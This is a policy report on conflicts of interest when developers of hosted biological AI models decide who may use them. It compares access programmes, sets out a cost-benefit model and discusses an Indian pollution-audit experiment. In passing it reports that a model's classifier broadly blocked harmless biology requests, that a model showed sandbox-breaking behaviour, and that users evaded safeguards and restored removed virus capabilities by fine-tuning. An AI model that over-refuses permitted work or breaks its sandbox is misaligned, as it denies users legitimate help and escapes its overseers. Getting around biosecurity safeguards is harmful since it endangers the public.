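# Conflicts of interest when developers of biological AI control access to their own models

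## What a hosted biology model is, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Biological AI tools are AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and make predictions or designs. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, and can download many of them freely. Others are hosted, which means they run only on the developer's servers, and the developer decides which applicants may use them, on what terms, and when their access ends. One reason to restrict access is public safety, since a few of these tools could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. But the developer is often also a business. It may earn money from the users it admits, compete with some of them in drug discovery, or run short of cash. The question is whether those interests can distort decisions the developer makes in the name of safety, and what would correct the distortion.

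### What the tools do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means working out that shape from the amino acid sequence. A laboratory studying a protein involved in a disease can enter the protein's sequence into AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and get back a predicted shape, which helps show where a drug might attach.

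Protein design does the reverse, with the user describing the protein they want and the model proposing a sequence. Biologists routinely use green fluorescent protein, which glows, to tag things inside cells. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, generated a working version whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe this result in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

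Some of these abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful work. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the example of tools that predict how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads. Such predictions are useful to vaccine developers, but also to someone trying to design a worse variant. A case from chemistry shows how small a change can turn a beneficial tool to harmful use. Researchers took a generative model built for drug discovery, switched its objective from minimising toxicity to maximising it, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known agents.

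A computer-generated list of molecules is still far from being a weapon. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a novel human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The closest result so far is probably a set of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers used the DNA models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete phage genomes, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable.

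Most tools raise no comparable worry. Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels. The lowest includes a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. The second includes a broad model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated by experiment. The third includes, for instance, a model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity. They reserve the highest level for something like a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on the effects of different variants.

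### Weights, hosting and control

A finished model consists of code, training data, and weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the code and weights can run the model without the developer. Users of a hosted model send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another, and they get back only the answers, not the weights.

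Hosting a model lets the developer keep controls it would lose by releasing the model for download. The developer can monitor use and screen requests for signs of a high-risk pathogen. Carter and Butchello report that even the number and pattern of a user's queries can be used to detect unusual activity. The developer can also refuse a request, reject an applicant, or later withdraw access from one user or everyone. Someone who has downloaded the full model can retrain it, remove its safeguards and share copies. Once all the parts are public, some version will probably stay public permanently.

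Users can weaken the safeguards inside an open model, as happened with Evo 2. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, which restored a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

Many releases fall between open and hosted. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 on Google DeepMind's servers, but only academics and other non-commercial users can request the weights. A developer concerned only with safety might not divide users by commercial status, although checking for an academic affiliation also keeps out anonymous users. A model family can also change category within a couple of years. EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 through an API and released a smaller version openly. The non-profit Biohub has since bought the company and released newer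 ESM models openly.

Hosting restricts users, but it also spares them the hardware and skill needed to run a downloaded model. Carter and Butchello would let people use a tool through an API on lighter checks than they would need to download it. For a medium-risk tool, an API user would have to be identifiable and legitimate, and a downloader would also have to show a reason for wanting it. However, the API user gives up the freedom to inspect the model and build on it without asking.

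Refusing an applicant access to a model also does little for safety if they can easily get a close substitute, though the applicant may still lose time and money. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular open structure predictor, would cost about $10,000 in rented computing. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that general AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools using published papers and open software.

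### Specialised models and general ones

Unlike the specialized tools above, general-purpose models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini learn mainly from text and code, but they now have strong biology skills too. They can plan experiments, operate the specialized tools for a user and sometimes do the design work themselves. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude autonomously designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and experiments validated the designs.

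Developers now restrict access to both general and specialist models, but in different ways. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026, describes trusted access programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that give vetted users capabilities the public does not get. At that time, Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considered safer. A developer can thus keep a general model open to nearly everyone while restricting one subject. Developers of specialist models more often restrict access to the whole model or its weights.

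In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research group Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other notable biological models. The commercial stakes presumably differ too, because biologists are a small part of the market for a general chatbot, while a firm that sells only a protein model depends on them.

### How many tools are open, and how many gated

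Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, assembled a dataset of 480 models for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They took 383 from the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's database and added 97 from five review articles. The selection favours influential models, so the dataset mainly covers the prominent part of the field.

Of the 383 models, 15.1% were fully open, meaning that their developers had released both the weights and the training code, and 7.6%, or about 29 models, were fully closed. For 47.3%, no disclosure about either was found, and the rest were mixed. Companies working alone had withheld the weights of 31% of their models, compared with 8% to 13% for other kinds of developer.

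These figures don't show how many models are gated, and no current count of hosted models with a vetting process seems to exist. "Closed" includes both models that outsiders can apply to use and models that never leave the company. Nearly half the field is also undisclosed, so the true figures could be quite different.

A second survey sorts tools by danger. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,107 biological AI tools according to Chan and colleagues, or 1,131 according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of RAND Europe slides (Zakaria, 2026). The researchers picked 57 state-of-the-art tools from these for close assessment. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 "red", for high concern, and 15 "amber", for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29, about half of a group chosen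 for being advanced, needed no immediate action.

Of the 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the 13 in the most worrying class, eight (61.5%) were fully open. The survey found no correlation between how misusable a tool was and how accessible it was.

Most biological tools are low-risk and at least partly open, so conflicts of interest over access concern a minority. The open tools may even be the larger security problem. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026), Steph Guerra of RAND said that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. The article treats open-source tools as more concerning than proprietary ones, to which access is already restricted. The minority could grow, because the usual remedy for a risky open tool is managed access, which limits use to users who meet set criteria. Every developer who adopts managed access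 then decides who may use its own tool.

### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). Thompson gave a patient's welfare and the validity of research as examples of primary interests, and financial gain as an example of a secondary interest.

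The US Institute of Medicine's 2009 report on conflicts of interest changed the wording from "tends to" to "risk". Its second chapter, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on judgment or actions. Under this definition, a conflict exists even if the secondary interest never sways anyone, so pointing one out doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct. Lemmens and Singer (1998), in *Bioethics for clinicians*, likewise see nothing inherently unethical in having a conflict of interest.

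Secondary interests, such as a company's interest in revenue, are usually legitimate. Their influence becomes undue when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision that should be based on it, which can happen without the decision-maker noticing. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, but the National Academies say explicitly that it is not necessarily more corrupting.

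The 2009 report gives several reasons why people accused of a conflict of interest cannot settle the matter by pointing to their actual decisions. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and an institution's motives are even harder to establish than an individual's. The people affected often cannot judge whether a decision was sound, or can do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side. All of these problems apply to model access, where a rejected applicant may have no way to compare its case with those of successful applicants.

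The definition applies less easily to a company than to a doctor, because a doctor has a recognised duty to patients while a company answers mainly to its owners. But a company that turns people away on safety grounds is asking everyone to accept its decision as a judgment about safety, which largely answers the objection that public safety was never its primary interest. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, took on this role in Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), where they committed to keeping their models from "threat actors" and opening them to "trusted partners". Their duty is self-imposed and weaker than a doctor's, but it is enough for the definition to apply.

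### Incompetence, corruption and honest disagreement

Suppose a developer turns down a small vaccine laboratory that had good reason to use its model. The reviewer may have done the job badly, for example by rejecting the laboratory because its country's institutions were unfamiliar. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions. Better training or clearer criteria would help with this kind of incompetence.

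Or a competitor of the laboratory may have paid the reviewer to reject it. That is corruption, because the reviewer knowingly sold the decision, whereas a conflict of interest can exist without a bribe or bad intent.

The reviewer may also have sincerely judged the risk too high, as the evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 participants in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In another study, on computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Two reviewers with nothing to gain could read those results and disagree about the vaccine laboratory. They might also weigh safety against scientific access differently. Both are primary interests, and the 2009 report calls a clash between primary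 interests a conflict of obligation.

If the developer has its own vaccine programme, it has a conflict of interest even if the refusal was correct. Such a conflict is hardest to detect on questions where people honestly disagree most, because a reviewer who leans towards the employer's advantage can nearly always cite a real study in support.

### The interests at stake

Developers of hosted models often have four secondary interests. The first is revenue and growth, which gives a developer reason to admit paying customers. The second is rivalry, which gives it reason to refuse, delay or underserve applicants whose products compete with its own. The third is the firm's survival, which can override its access policy, because a company that is running out of money or has a new owner may change its terms or switch the model off. The fourth is freedom from scrutiny, which gives it reason to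 keep out researchers who might publish a model's flaws and to explain its decisions as little as possible. Ruiz Serra and colleagues see a "structural tension" wherever the same companies develop a technology, deploy it and set its safety standards, particularly if independent verification is limited.

Among these interests, the wish for revenue tends to make developers loosen access, while rivalry tends to make them tighten it, at least for some applicants. A strict or lax policy is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. Self-interest can also promote safety, because a developer would have a great deal to lose if its model contributed to an outbreak.

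## How developers decide who may use their models

Someone who wants to use a restricted biology model has to be eligible to apply, show who they are and perhaps explain what they want the model for. After approving an applicant, the developer monitors their use and sometimes requires them to renew their access. The developer writes and applies the rules at every stage.

This section follows four programmes, two of them run by Google DeepMind. Its rules for AlphaFold 3's weights are on the request form, *AlphaFold 3*, and its rules for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of genetic variants, are in the *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025). The other two programmes cover general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives chosen customers a version of the company's services with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has separate entry requirements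 for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. Anthropic opened its Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists use the program to apply for access to Mythos, the company's strongest model for biology.

| Programme | Who may apply | What the developer asks for or considers | After admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 weights | People at non-commercial organisations | Name, country and work email; the organisation's name, country and web page | No sharing outside the organisation; Google keeps a record of each download |
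| AlphaGenome API | Individuals, non-commercial organisations and journalists | Google may ask for name, organisation and other identifying details at any time | Each access key is personal |
| OpenAI special access | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | The institution's governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls | Fewer restrictions than in the standard service |
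| Anthropic verification programme | Life-science professionals | Anthropic vets the organisation before giving access to Mythos | Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default; users renew their authorisation |

The AlphaFold 3 form matters only to people who want the weights themselves, since the hosted version, AlphaFold Server, is open to anyone.

### Checks that match the risk

Carter and Butchello's four risk levels offer something to compare these rules with, because each level comes with its own checks on users.

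| Risk level | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to want the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to want the tool |

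To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user would pass an automated check of their email address or phone number. They would also show a link to an institution or group with a proper interest in biological AI tools, for example through an institutional email address. To show a reason for wanting the tool, they would speak to the reviewer by phone or video, or produce government identification, and then point to relevant publications, conferences or employment. At the strictest level, the reviewer would look into the project itself, perhaps by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

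Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that make DNA to order. Those companies are stricter with their riskiest orders, and often want signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The extra strictness seems reasonable, since a DNA company ships physical material and a model returns only a prediction or a design.

Three features raise the level assigned to a model: new experimental data in its training or validation, an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across a wide range of organisms. There is no established method for weighing these features, and Carter and Butchello describe well-resourced developers' assessments of their own tools as ad hoc. A developer that assesses its own model therefore largely decides how strict its access controls should be before anyone applies for access.

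### Who may apply

A university laboratory working on a vaccine against a mosquito-borne virus can apply for AlphaFold 3's weights and use AlphaGenome, because a university is a non-commercial organisation. If its members left to found a company, they could do neither. Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaGenome bar companies from using it even for non-commercial research. Google's staff have little discretion at this stage, because eligibility depends almost entirely on the kind of organisation the applicant belongs to.

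OpenAI keeps more discretion over who gets access. A laboratory can apply only if its university is already a customer with a service agreement, and even then the programme is open only to "select" institutions. Applications go through the university's account representative, whose usual job is presumably to keep the university satisfied as a customer.

Anthropic's programme gives life-science professionals access to several of its models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). For Mythos, though, the company vets organisations, so a scientist without an institution may struggle to get access.

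None of Carter and Butchello's levels depends on whether the user is commercial or has a contract with the developer. A company with a relevant mission could pass even their strictest checks.

### Checking identity and institution

Google DeepMind asks people requesting AlphaFold 3's weights to provide a web page that confirms their organisation exists. If the organisation has no website, a LinkedIn page or company listing is enough. A reviewer would need more judgement to approve a new institute with only a LinkedIn page than to approve a famous university's vaccine laboratory.

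Carter and Butchello suggest roughly these checks for downloading a low-risk model, at level 2. AlphaFold 3 may not need them. It predicts the shapes that biological molecules form together, much like their level 1 example, which predicts protein interactions. An assessor could place AlphaFold 3 higher because it handles so many kinds of molecule. But if level 1 is right, biosecurity doesn't explain Google's form, which is more likely meant to keep out commercial users.

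Google DeepMind can check the identity of AlphaGenome users after they have started work. Under the terms of 25 June 2025, it may ask users for their name, organisation and other identifying information, and they must answer promptly and in full. The terms set no conditions for such a request, so the company can choose whom to ask and when. Members of the same laboratory may not share an access key, which should make it easier to connect a query with a person.

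If AlphaGenome belongs at level 2, alongside other broad models of DNA sequences, Carter and Butchello would let anyone use it through an API without any check. Identity checks can also deter honest users. One person they interviewed thought some scientists might be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

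### Checking the purpose

The laboratory's reason for wanting a model matters more with OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems because they can help with many biological tasks. Anthropic judged that Fable 5, the public version of its leading model in August 2026, could give a malicious user abilities they could not get elsewhere. Carter and Butchello wrote their levels for specialised tools, but a general model that dangerous would presumably belong at level 3 or 4. Anyone using it through an API would have to be identifiable and legitimate, and at level 4 they would also need a reason for using it.

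An applicant's stated purpose is hard to verify. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning harm could claim to be doing the same kind of work. Carter and Butchello suggest looking for corroboration, such as a grant or a colleague who can confirm the project.

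OpenAI considers a range of indicators of an institution's governance and safety before granting access. Security controls are probably easier to check than a scientist's intentions, but a large pharmaceutical company will have more controls to show than a small laboratory. OpenAI also decides how much each indicator counts.

### The decision

Google DeepMind states that Google grants access to AlphaFold 3's weights at its "sole discretion". This wording allows Google to refuse an applicant who meets every condition on the form, without giving a reason. Google probably uses this discretion sparingly, since it aims to respond within two or three business days, which wouldn't leave much time to look into anyone's research. OpenAI's reference to "select" institutions leaves it similar freedom to refuse.

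Carter and Butchello want the criteria for access to be transparent, defensible and consistent, but they accept that decisions will ultimately depend on the good faith of the people who make them. One of their interviewees wanted a human, rather than automated checks, to evaluate what applicants submit. This would help an applicant such as a new institute that has only a LinkedIn page. It also makes the decision the point where a secondary interest can most easily enter, because a reviewer who is free to make exceptions can make them for bad reasons.

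### Decisions that software makes

Most people use general-purpose models without applying for access, and software limits what they can do. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable is open to the public. Mythos is available only through trusted access programmes and has safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A smaller AI system, called a safety classifier, identifies the requests that Fable passes to a less capable model.

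Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier that sends biology requests to a weaker model, and in its own tests about 85% fewer were sent there. Access improved mainly for everyday health questions, education and clinical work, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Version 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than version 5.1. It still blocked most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

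No person judges these requests one by one, so whoever writes the classifier's rules decides which requests to allow. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company when it rewrote the rules. It also deliberately kept a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

Where Anthropic draws this line also affects how many scientists need the verification programme. If Fable answered questions about virology, the vaccine laboratory might never have to apply.

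### Monitoring, renewal and suspension

Google can't monitor how people use downloaded weights, so Google DeepMind puts a unique identifier in each AlphaFold 3 file, and Google may keep time-stamped records of who requested and downloaded it. The identifiers and records could help trace a leaked copy to the person who first received it, but they wouldn't show how anyone had used the model.

Hosted models allow closer supervision. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Carter and Butchello suggest extra verification for people who send unusually many queries, which would leave the developer to decide what counts as unusual. They also say that a flagged request could lead to a follow-up with the user or a refusal. A few participants in their project raised the possibility of a link to law enforcement. Carter and Butchello consider many of these methods underdeveloped.

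Anthropic's programme has standard and high-risk authorisations, and users must renew both. Carter and Butchello's table of user checks doesn't include renewal. It seems a sensible addition, since a laboratory's staff and projects change, but it also gives the developer a regular chance to drop a user it no longer wants.

Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaGenome let Google end a user's access if the user breaks the rules, if the law requires it, or if Google believes the user's conduct causes harm or legal liability, including liability for Google itself. The user must then delete their results and is not allowed to apply again.

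Developers don't always make the final decision. Anthropic restored access to an earlier version, Mythos 5, for a set of US organisations after the US government approved it.

### Reasons other than biosecurity

Some of these conditions have little to do with biosecurity. Similarly, people who had introduced or considered managed access told Carter and Butchello that biosecurity was often only one factor among many. Commercial considerations, licences from the developers of databases or tools, and norms about sharing data could also influence their decisions. One small foundation restricted its datasets mainly to give the scientists who contributed them time to publish or file for patents.

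This finding comes from six interviews. The organisations included US national laboratories as well as that foundation, so we can't use it to judge how much commercial considerations influence access decisions at Google or OpenAI. It does suggest that mixed motives are common even where nobody is selling a model. Carter and Butchello also note that commercial developers often consider security and misuse when they decide on access.

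Google charges nothing for AlphaFold 3's weights but understandably keeps commercial use of the model for itself. Anthropic says it blocked nearly all biology in Fable 5 both to prevent misuse and to avoid holding the model back from everyone else for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. But when a developer applies commercial conditions and safety checks in the same procedure, a rejected applicant can't easily tell which one led to the rejection.

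### The case for letting developers decide

Developers nevertheless have advantages in controlling access, starting with their knowledge of the model. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's classifier over several weeks, retrained it and tested the result. To do the same, an outside body would have needed access to the classifier, its training data and the company's tests of what Fable could do. But according to Carter and Butchello, a good assessment of danger also draws on people who understand how bioweapons development works and where it gets stuck, and many developers have no access to such people.

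Developers of hosted models also hold the logs of how their models are used. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts of potential concern, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Anthropic Says It Blocked Attempts to Use AI for Bioweapon Research* (2026). The people involved were working scientists who had tried to get around the safeguards or obscure the purpose of their research. One case involved a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity.

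Entry checks alone might well have missed this, since working scientists are the people who pass them. However, Anthropic could not determine whether anyone meant harm. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus, and a laboratory developing a vaccine against it could easily send similar requests.

Logs can also expose stolen accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that thefts of business customers' credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Vetting offers little protection because the thief is using the identity of someone who has already passed. But Anthropic's own plans weaken the argument that the developer must hold the logs. The company intends to let customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, while automated monitoring runs on it there. If that works, an independent body might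 be able to do some of the monitoring too.

Developers can also act faster than any outside committee, because the developer of a hosted model can block a request before the user gets an answer. This only helps if the controls are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The lapse was probably less dangerous because contractors are not anonymous members of the public, and Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report. Even so, it lasted 11 months at a company that relies on such classifiers to keep its public models safe.

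Controlling access also takes money and staff time. The smaller organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed mentioned cloud hosting and legal fees, and someone has to verify each user. Academic developers often have no funding or staff for this, and turnover can make even a simple registration process hard to maintain over the years. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can presumably afford it. A rule that took vetting away from developers without funding a replacement could leave some risky tools with no vetting at all.

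Organisations other than companies can also manage access to models. Interviewees at US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that their labs had the computing power, legal support and staff to do so, even for very large models. One interviewee doubted that platforms run by US organisations would suit models meant for users around the world.

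## How revenue and growth bear on who is approved

A developer that charges for its model earns money only from the applicants it approves. If an approved applicant later misuses the model, most of the damage falls on other people. A developer that considered only its own finances would therefore approve some applicants whom a neutral judge would refuse, and turn away harmless applicants who can't pay. If it stood to lose enough money from a disaster, it could also be stricter than the public would want.

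### The arithmetic of one approval

Suppose a small biotechnology company applies to use a hosted model for a year. The calculation below shows where the developer's interest differs from the public's. It uses invented, round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit to society from the applicant's use of the model | $200,000 |
| p | Probability that approval leads to serious misuse | Varies by applicant |
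| H | Harm to society if the misuse happens | $10 billion |
| r | Revenue the developer gains from the applicant | $50,000 |
| v | Cost of vetting the applicant | $500 |
| c | Business the developer loses if the applicant is a rival | $0 |
| s | Developer's own loss in a disaster, as a share of H | 0.001 |

Both b and p count only what approval adds. If the applicant could easily get a close substitute elsewhere, both would be smaller.

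Society gains from an approval when the benefit, less the cost of vetting, exceeds the expected harm:

b − v > pH

Revenue doesn't appear here because it only moves money from the applicant to the developer. A developer thinking of its own accounts would approve on a different condition:

r − c − v > spH

With the invented numbers, society would gain $199,500 from approving the applicant and could lose $10 billion in a disaster, so it should approve only if p is below about 1 in 50,000. The developer would gain $49,500 and could lose $10 million, so it would approve if p is below about 1 in 200. It would therefore accept customers up to roughly 250 times as risky as society should.

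An applicant between those limits might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse. The expected harm would be $10 million, or 50 times the benefit, but the developer would bear only $10,000 of it. Approving the applicant would therefore give the developer an expected net gain of $39,500.

If the applicant is instead a university laboratory whose work is just as valuable but which pays nothing, r is zero and the developer loses $500 on vetting with no revenue to offset it. The developer therefore refuses the laboratory at any p, even if misuse is impossible, although approval would benefit society at any p below 1 in 50,000. The same developer is far too lax with paying customers and too strict with everyone else, yet its overall refusal rate could look reasonable.

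The developer's limit equals society's when s, the developer's share of the harm, equals its share of the net benefit, (r − c − v) / (b − v). Here that is 49,500 / 199,500, or about a quarter. The developer then has reason to weigh harm against benefit as society would. To bear that share, it would have to stand to lose about $2.5 billion in the disaster, rather than $10 million.

Reviewers probably don't explicitly multiply s by p by H, but a conflict of interest could still distort their estimate of p, the chance of misuse, which nobody can measure. Suppose one expert puts a laboratory's chance of misuse at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and the laboratory fails society's test on the first estimate but passes on the second. A reviewer whose employer wants the contract could then approve the laboratory just by finding the second expert slightly more convincing.

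### Thin vetting and future customers

The calculation treats the cost of vetting as fixed, but developers choose how thoroughly to vet. Suppose an applicant has a 1 in 40,000 chance of misusing the model, slightly too high for approval to benefit society. For another $5,000, a reviewer could read grant documents and speak to colleagues, and applicants who passed this check would be half as likely to misuse the model. The expected harm to society would drop by $125,000, enough to justify approval. The developer's own expected loss would drop by only $125. Because it would have approved the applicant anyway, the extra check would leave it $4,875 worse off.

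Spending too little on vetting applicants may matter more in practice than knowingly approving dangerous people. A company can believe its approvals are all sound without having spent enough to find out whether they are.

Growth widens the gap. If investors value a company at ten times its annual revenue, a customer paying $50,000 a year adds $500,000 to the company's value. Substituting that figure for r raises the developer's limit from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. A company trying to raise money may also care more about signing a well-known drug maker than about the fee.

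The prospect of future sales also gives developers some reason to approve academics who don't pay. A student who learns to work with one company's AI may later ask an employer to buy it. SiliconANGLE noted that OpenAI's free ChatGPT programme for academic researchers could help the company's revenue growth in higher education. If giving a laboratory free access has a one in ten chance of leading to a $50,000 contract, that access is worth $5,000 to the developer, which would then approve the laboratory at any p below about 1 in 2,200. This threshold is still much laxer than society's limit. The prediction that developers always refuse unpaid academics therefore depends on ignoring any revenue those academics might bring in later.

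Companies value academics as users. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 places for scientists on Claude subscriptions, with standard seats free for a year and larger ones at $15 a month. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offered free ChatGPT to up to 200,000 researchers in November 2026. But these are mainly subscriptions to general products. OpenAI keeps its researcher programme separate from access to GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-science model, so the 200,000 places don't show how it treats academics who apply for vetted access.

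### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

A proper test of the calculation would require a developer's approvals and refusals, its risk assessment of each applicant, and the amount each applicant would have paid. No developer seems to have published such a record. The best evidence that payment biases this kind of judgment comes from another industry.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

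Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

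The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the rest as they were. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
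- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Toward the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The comparison showed that 29% of the audit readings at these plants falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low figure. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that pollution was below the limit. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut back the most.

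Perhaps the most telling result comes from the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully where the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the new system had not simply attracted better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of central payment from that of random assignment or repeat visits. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries.

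The Gujarat findings apply only partly to AI developers. Like the auditors, developers take money from the parties they judge and risk losing business if they are strict. But a Gujarat plant could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, whereas an applicant refused by the only developer of a specialised model has no other supplier. The comparison is closer for general-purpose AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted access programmes and a pharmaceutical company can threaten to move its business from one to another.

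Checking is much harder with AI, though. An engineer can remeasure a factory's chimney ten days later, but no similar measurement can check an estimate of the chance that a scientist will misuse a model, so a biased estimate could survive indefinitely. On the other hand, an auditor suffers little when a factory pollutes a river, while a developer would suffer at least something if its model contributed to an outbreak. The experiment is good evidence that payment biases judgment in the direction the calculation predicts, and that formal safeguards may not stop it. It provides little evidence of how large the bias would be at an AI company. It also doesn't settle whether assigning reviewers independently would work for AI, which the section on remedies covers.

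Companies that make DNA to order are a closer case, because they earn money on each order and are expected to refuse dangerous ones. In a supervised test in 2024, most of the suppliers tested filled orders that good screening should have stopped. That may reflect poor screening methods more than a desire for sales. In May 2025, an executive order called for revising the US government's screening rules, and screening methods are also changing. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that two organisations, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, are using GPT-Rosalind for DNA screening. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that Fourth Eon screens sequences by their function, including those of new designs. Better software would help a supplier that wants to catch dangerous orders, but the supplier would still lose a sale each time it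 refused one.

### Why the Fable 5 record fits two explanations

Anthropic tightened and then loosened its controls on biology in Fable 5, and the case is one of the better documented of its kind. The near-total block at launch affected paying customers differently depending on how they used the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps passed a flagged question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while API customers got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

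The launch has a plain commercial explanation. The alternative was to hold the whole model back until the classifier improved. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the company's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. Not all of that depended on one new model, but a long delay could still have been expensive. Biologists are a small part of the market, so blocking their subject let the company launch on time at little cost in revenue.

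But a careful developer with no interest in money might also have blocked nearly all biology. Anthropic had judged the model dangerous in the wrong hands, and its classifier couldn't yet separate dangerous biology from harmless biology with much precision. The broad block kept the danger down while still letting people outside biology, such as programmers and lawyers, use the model.

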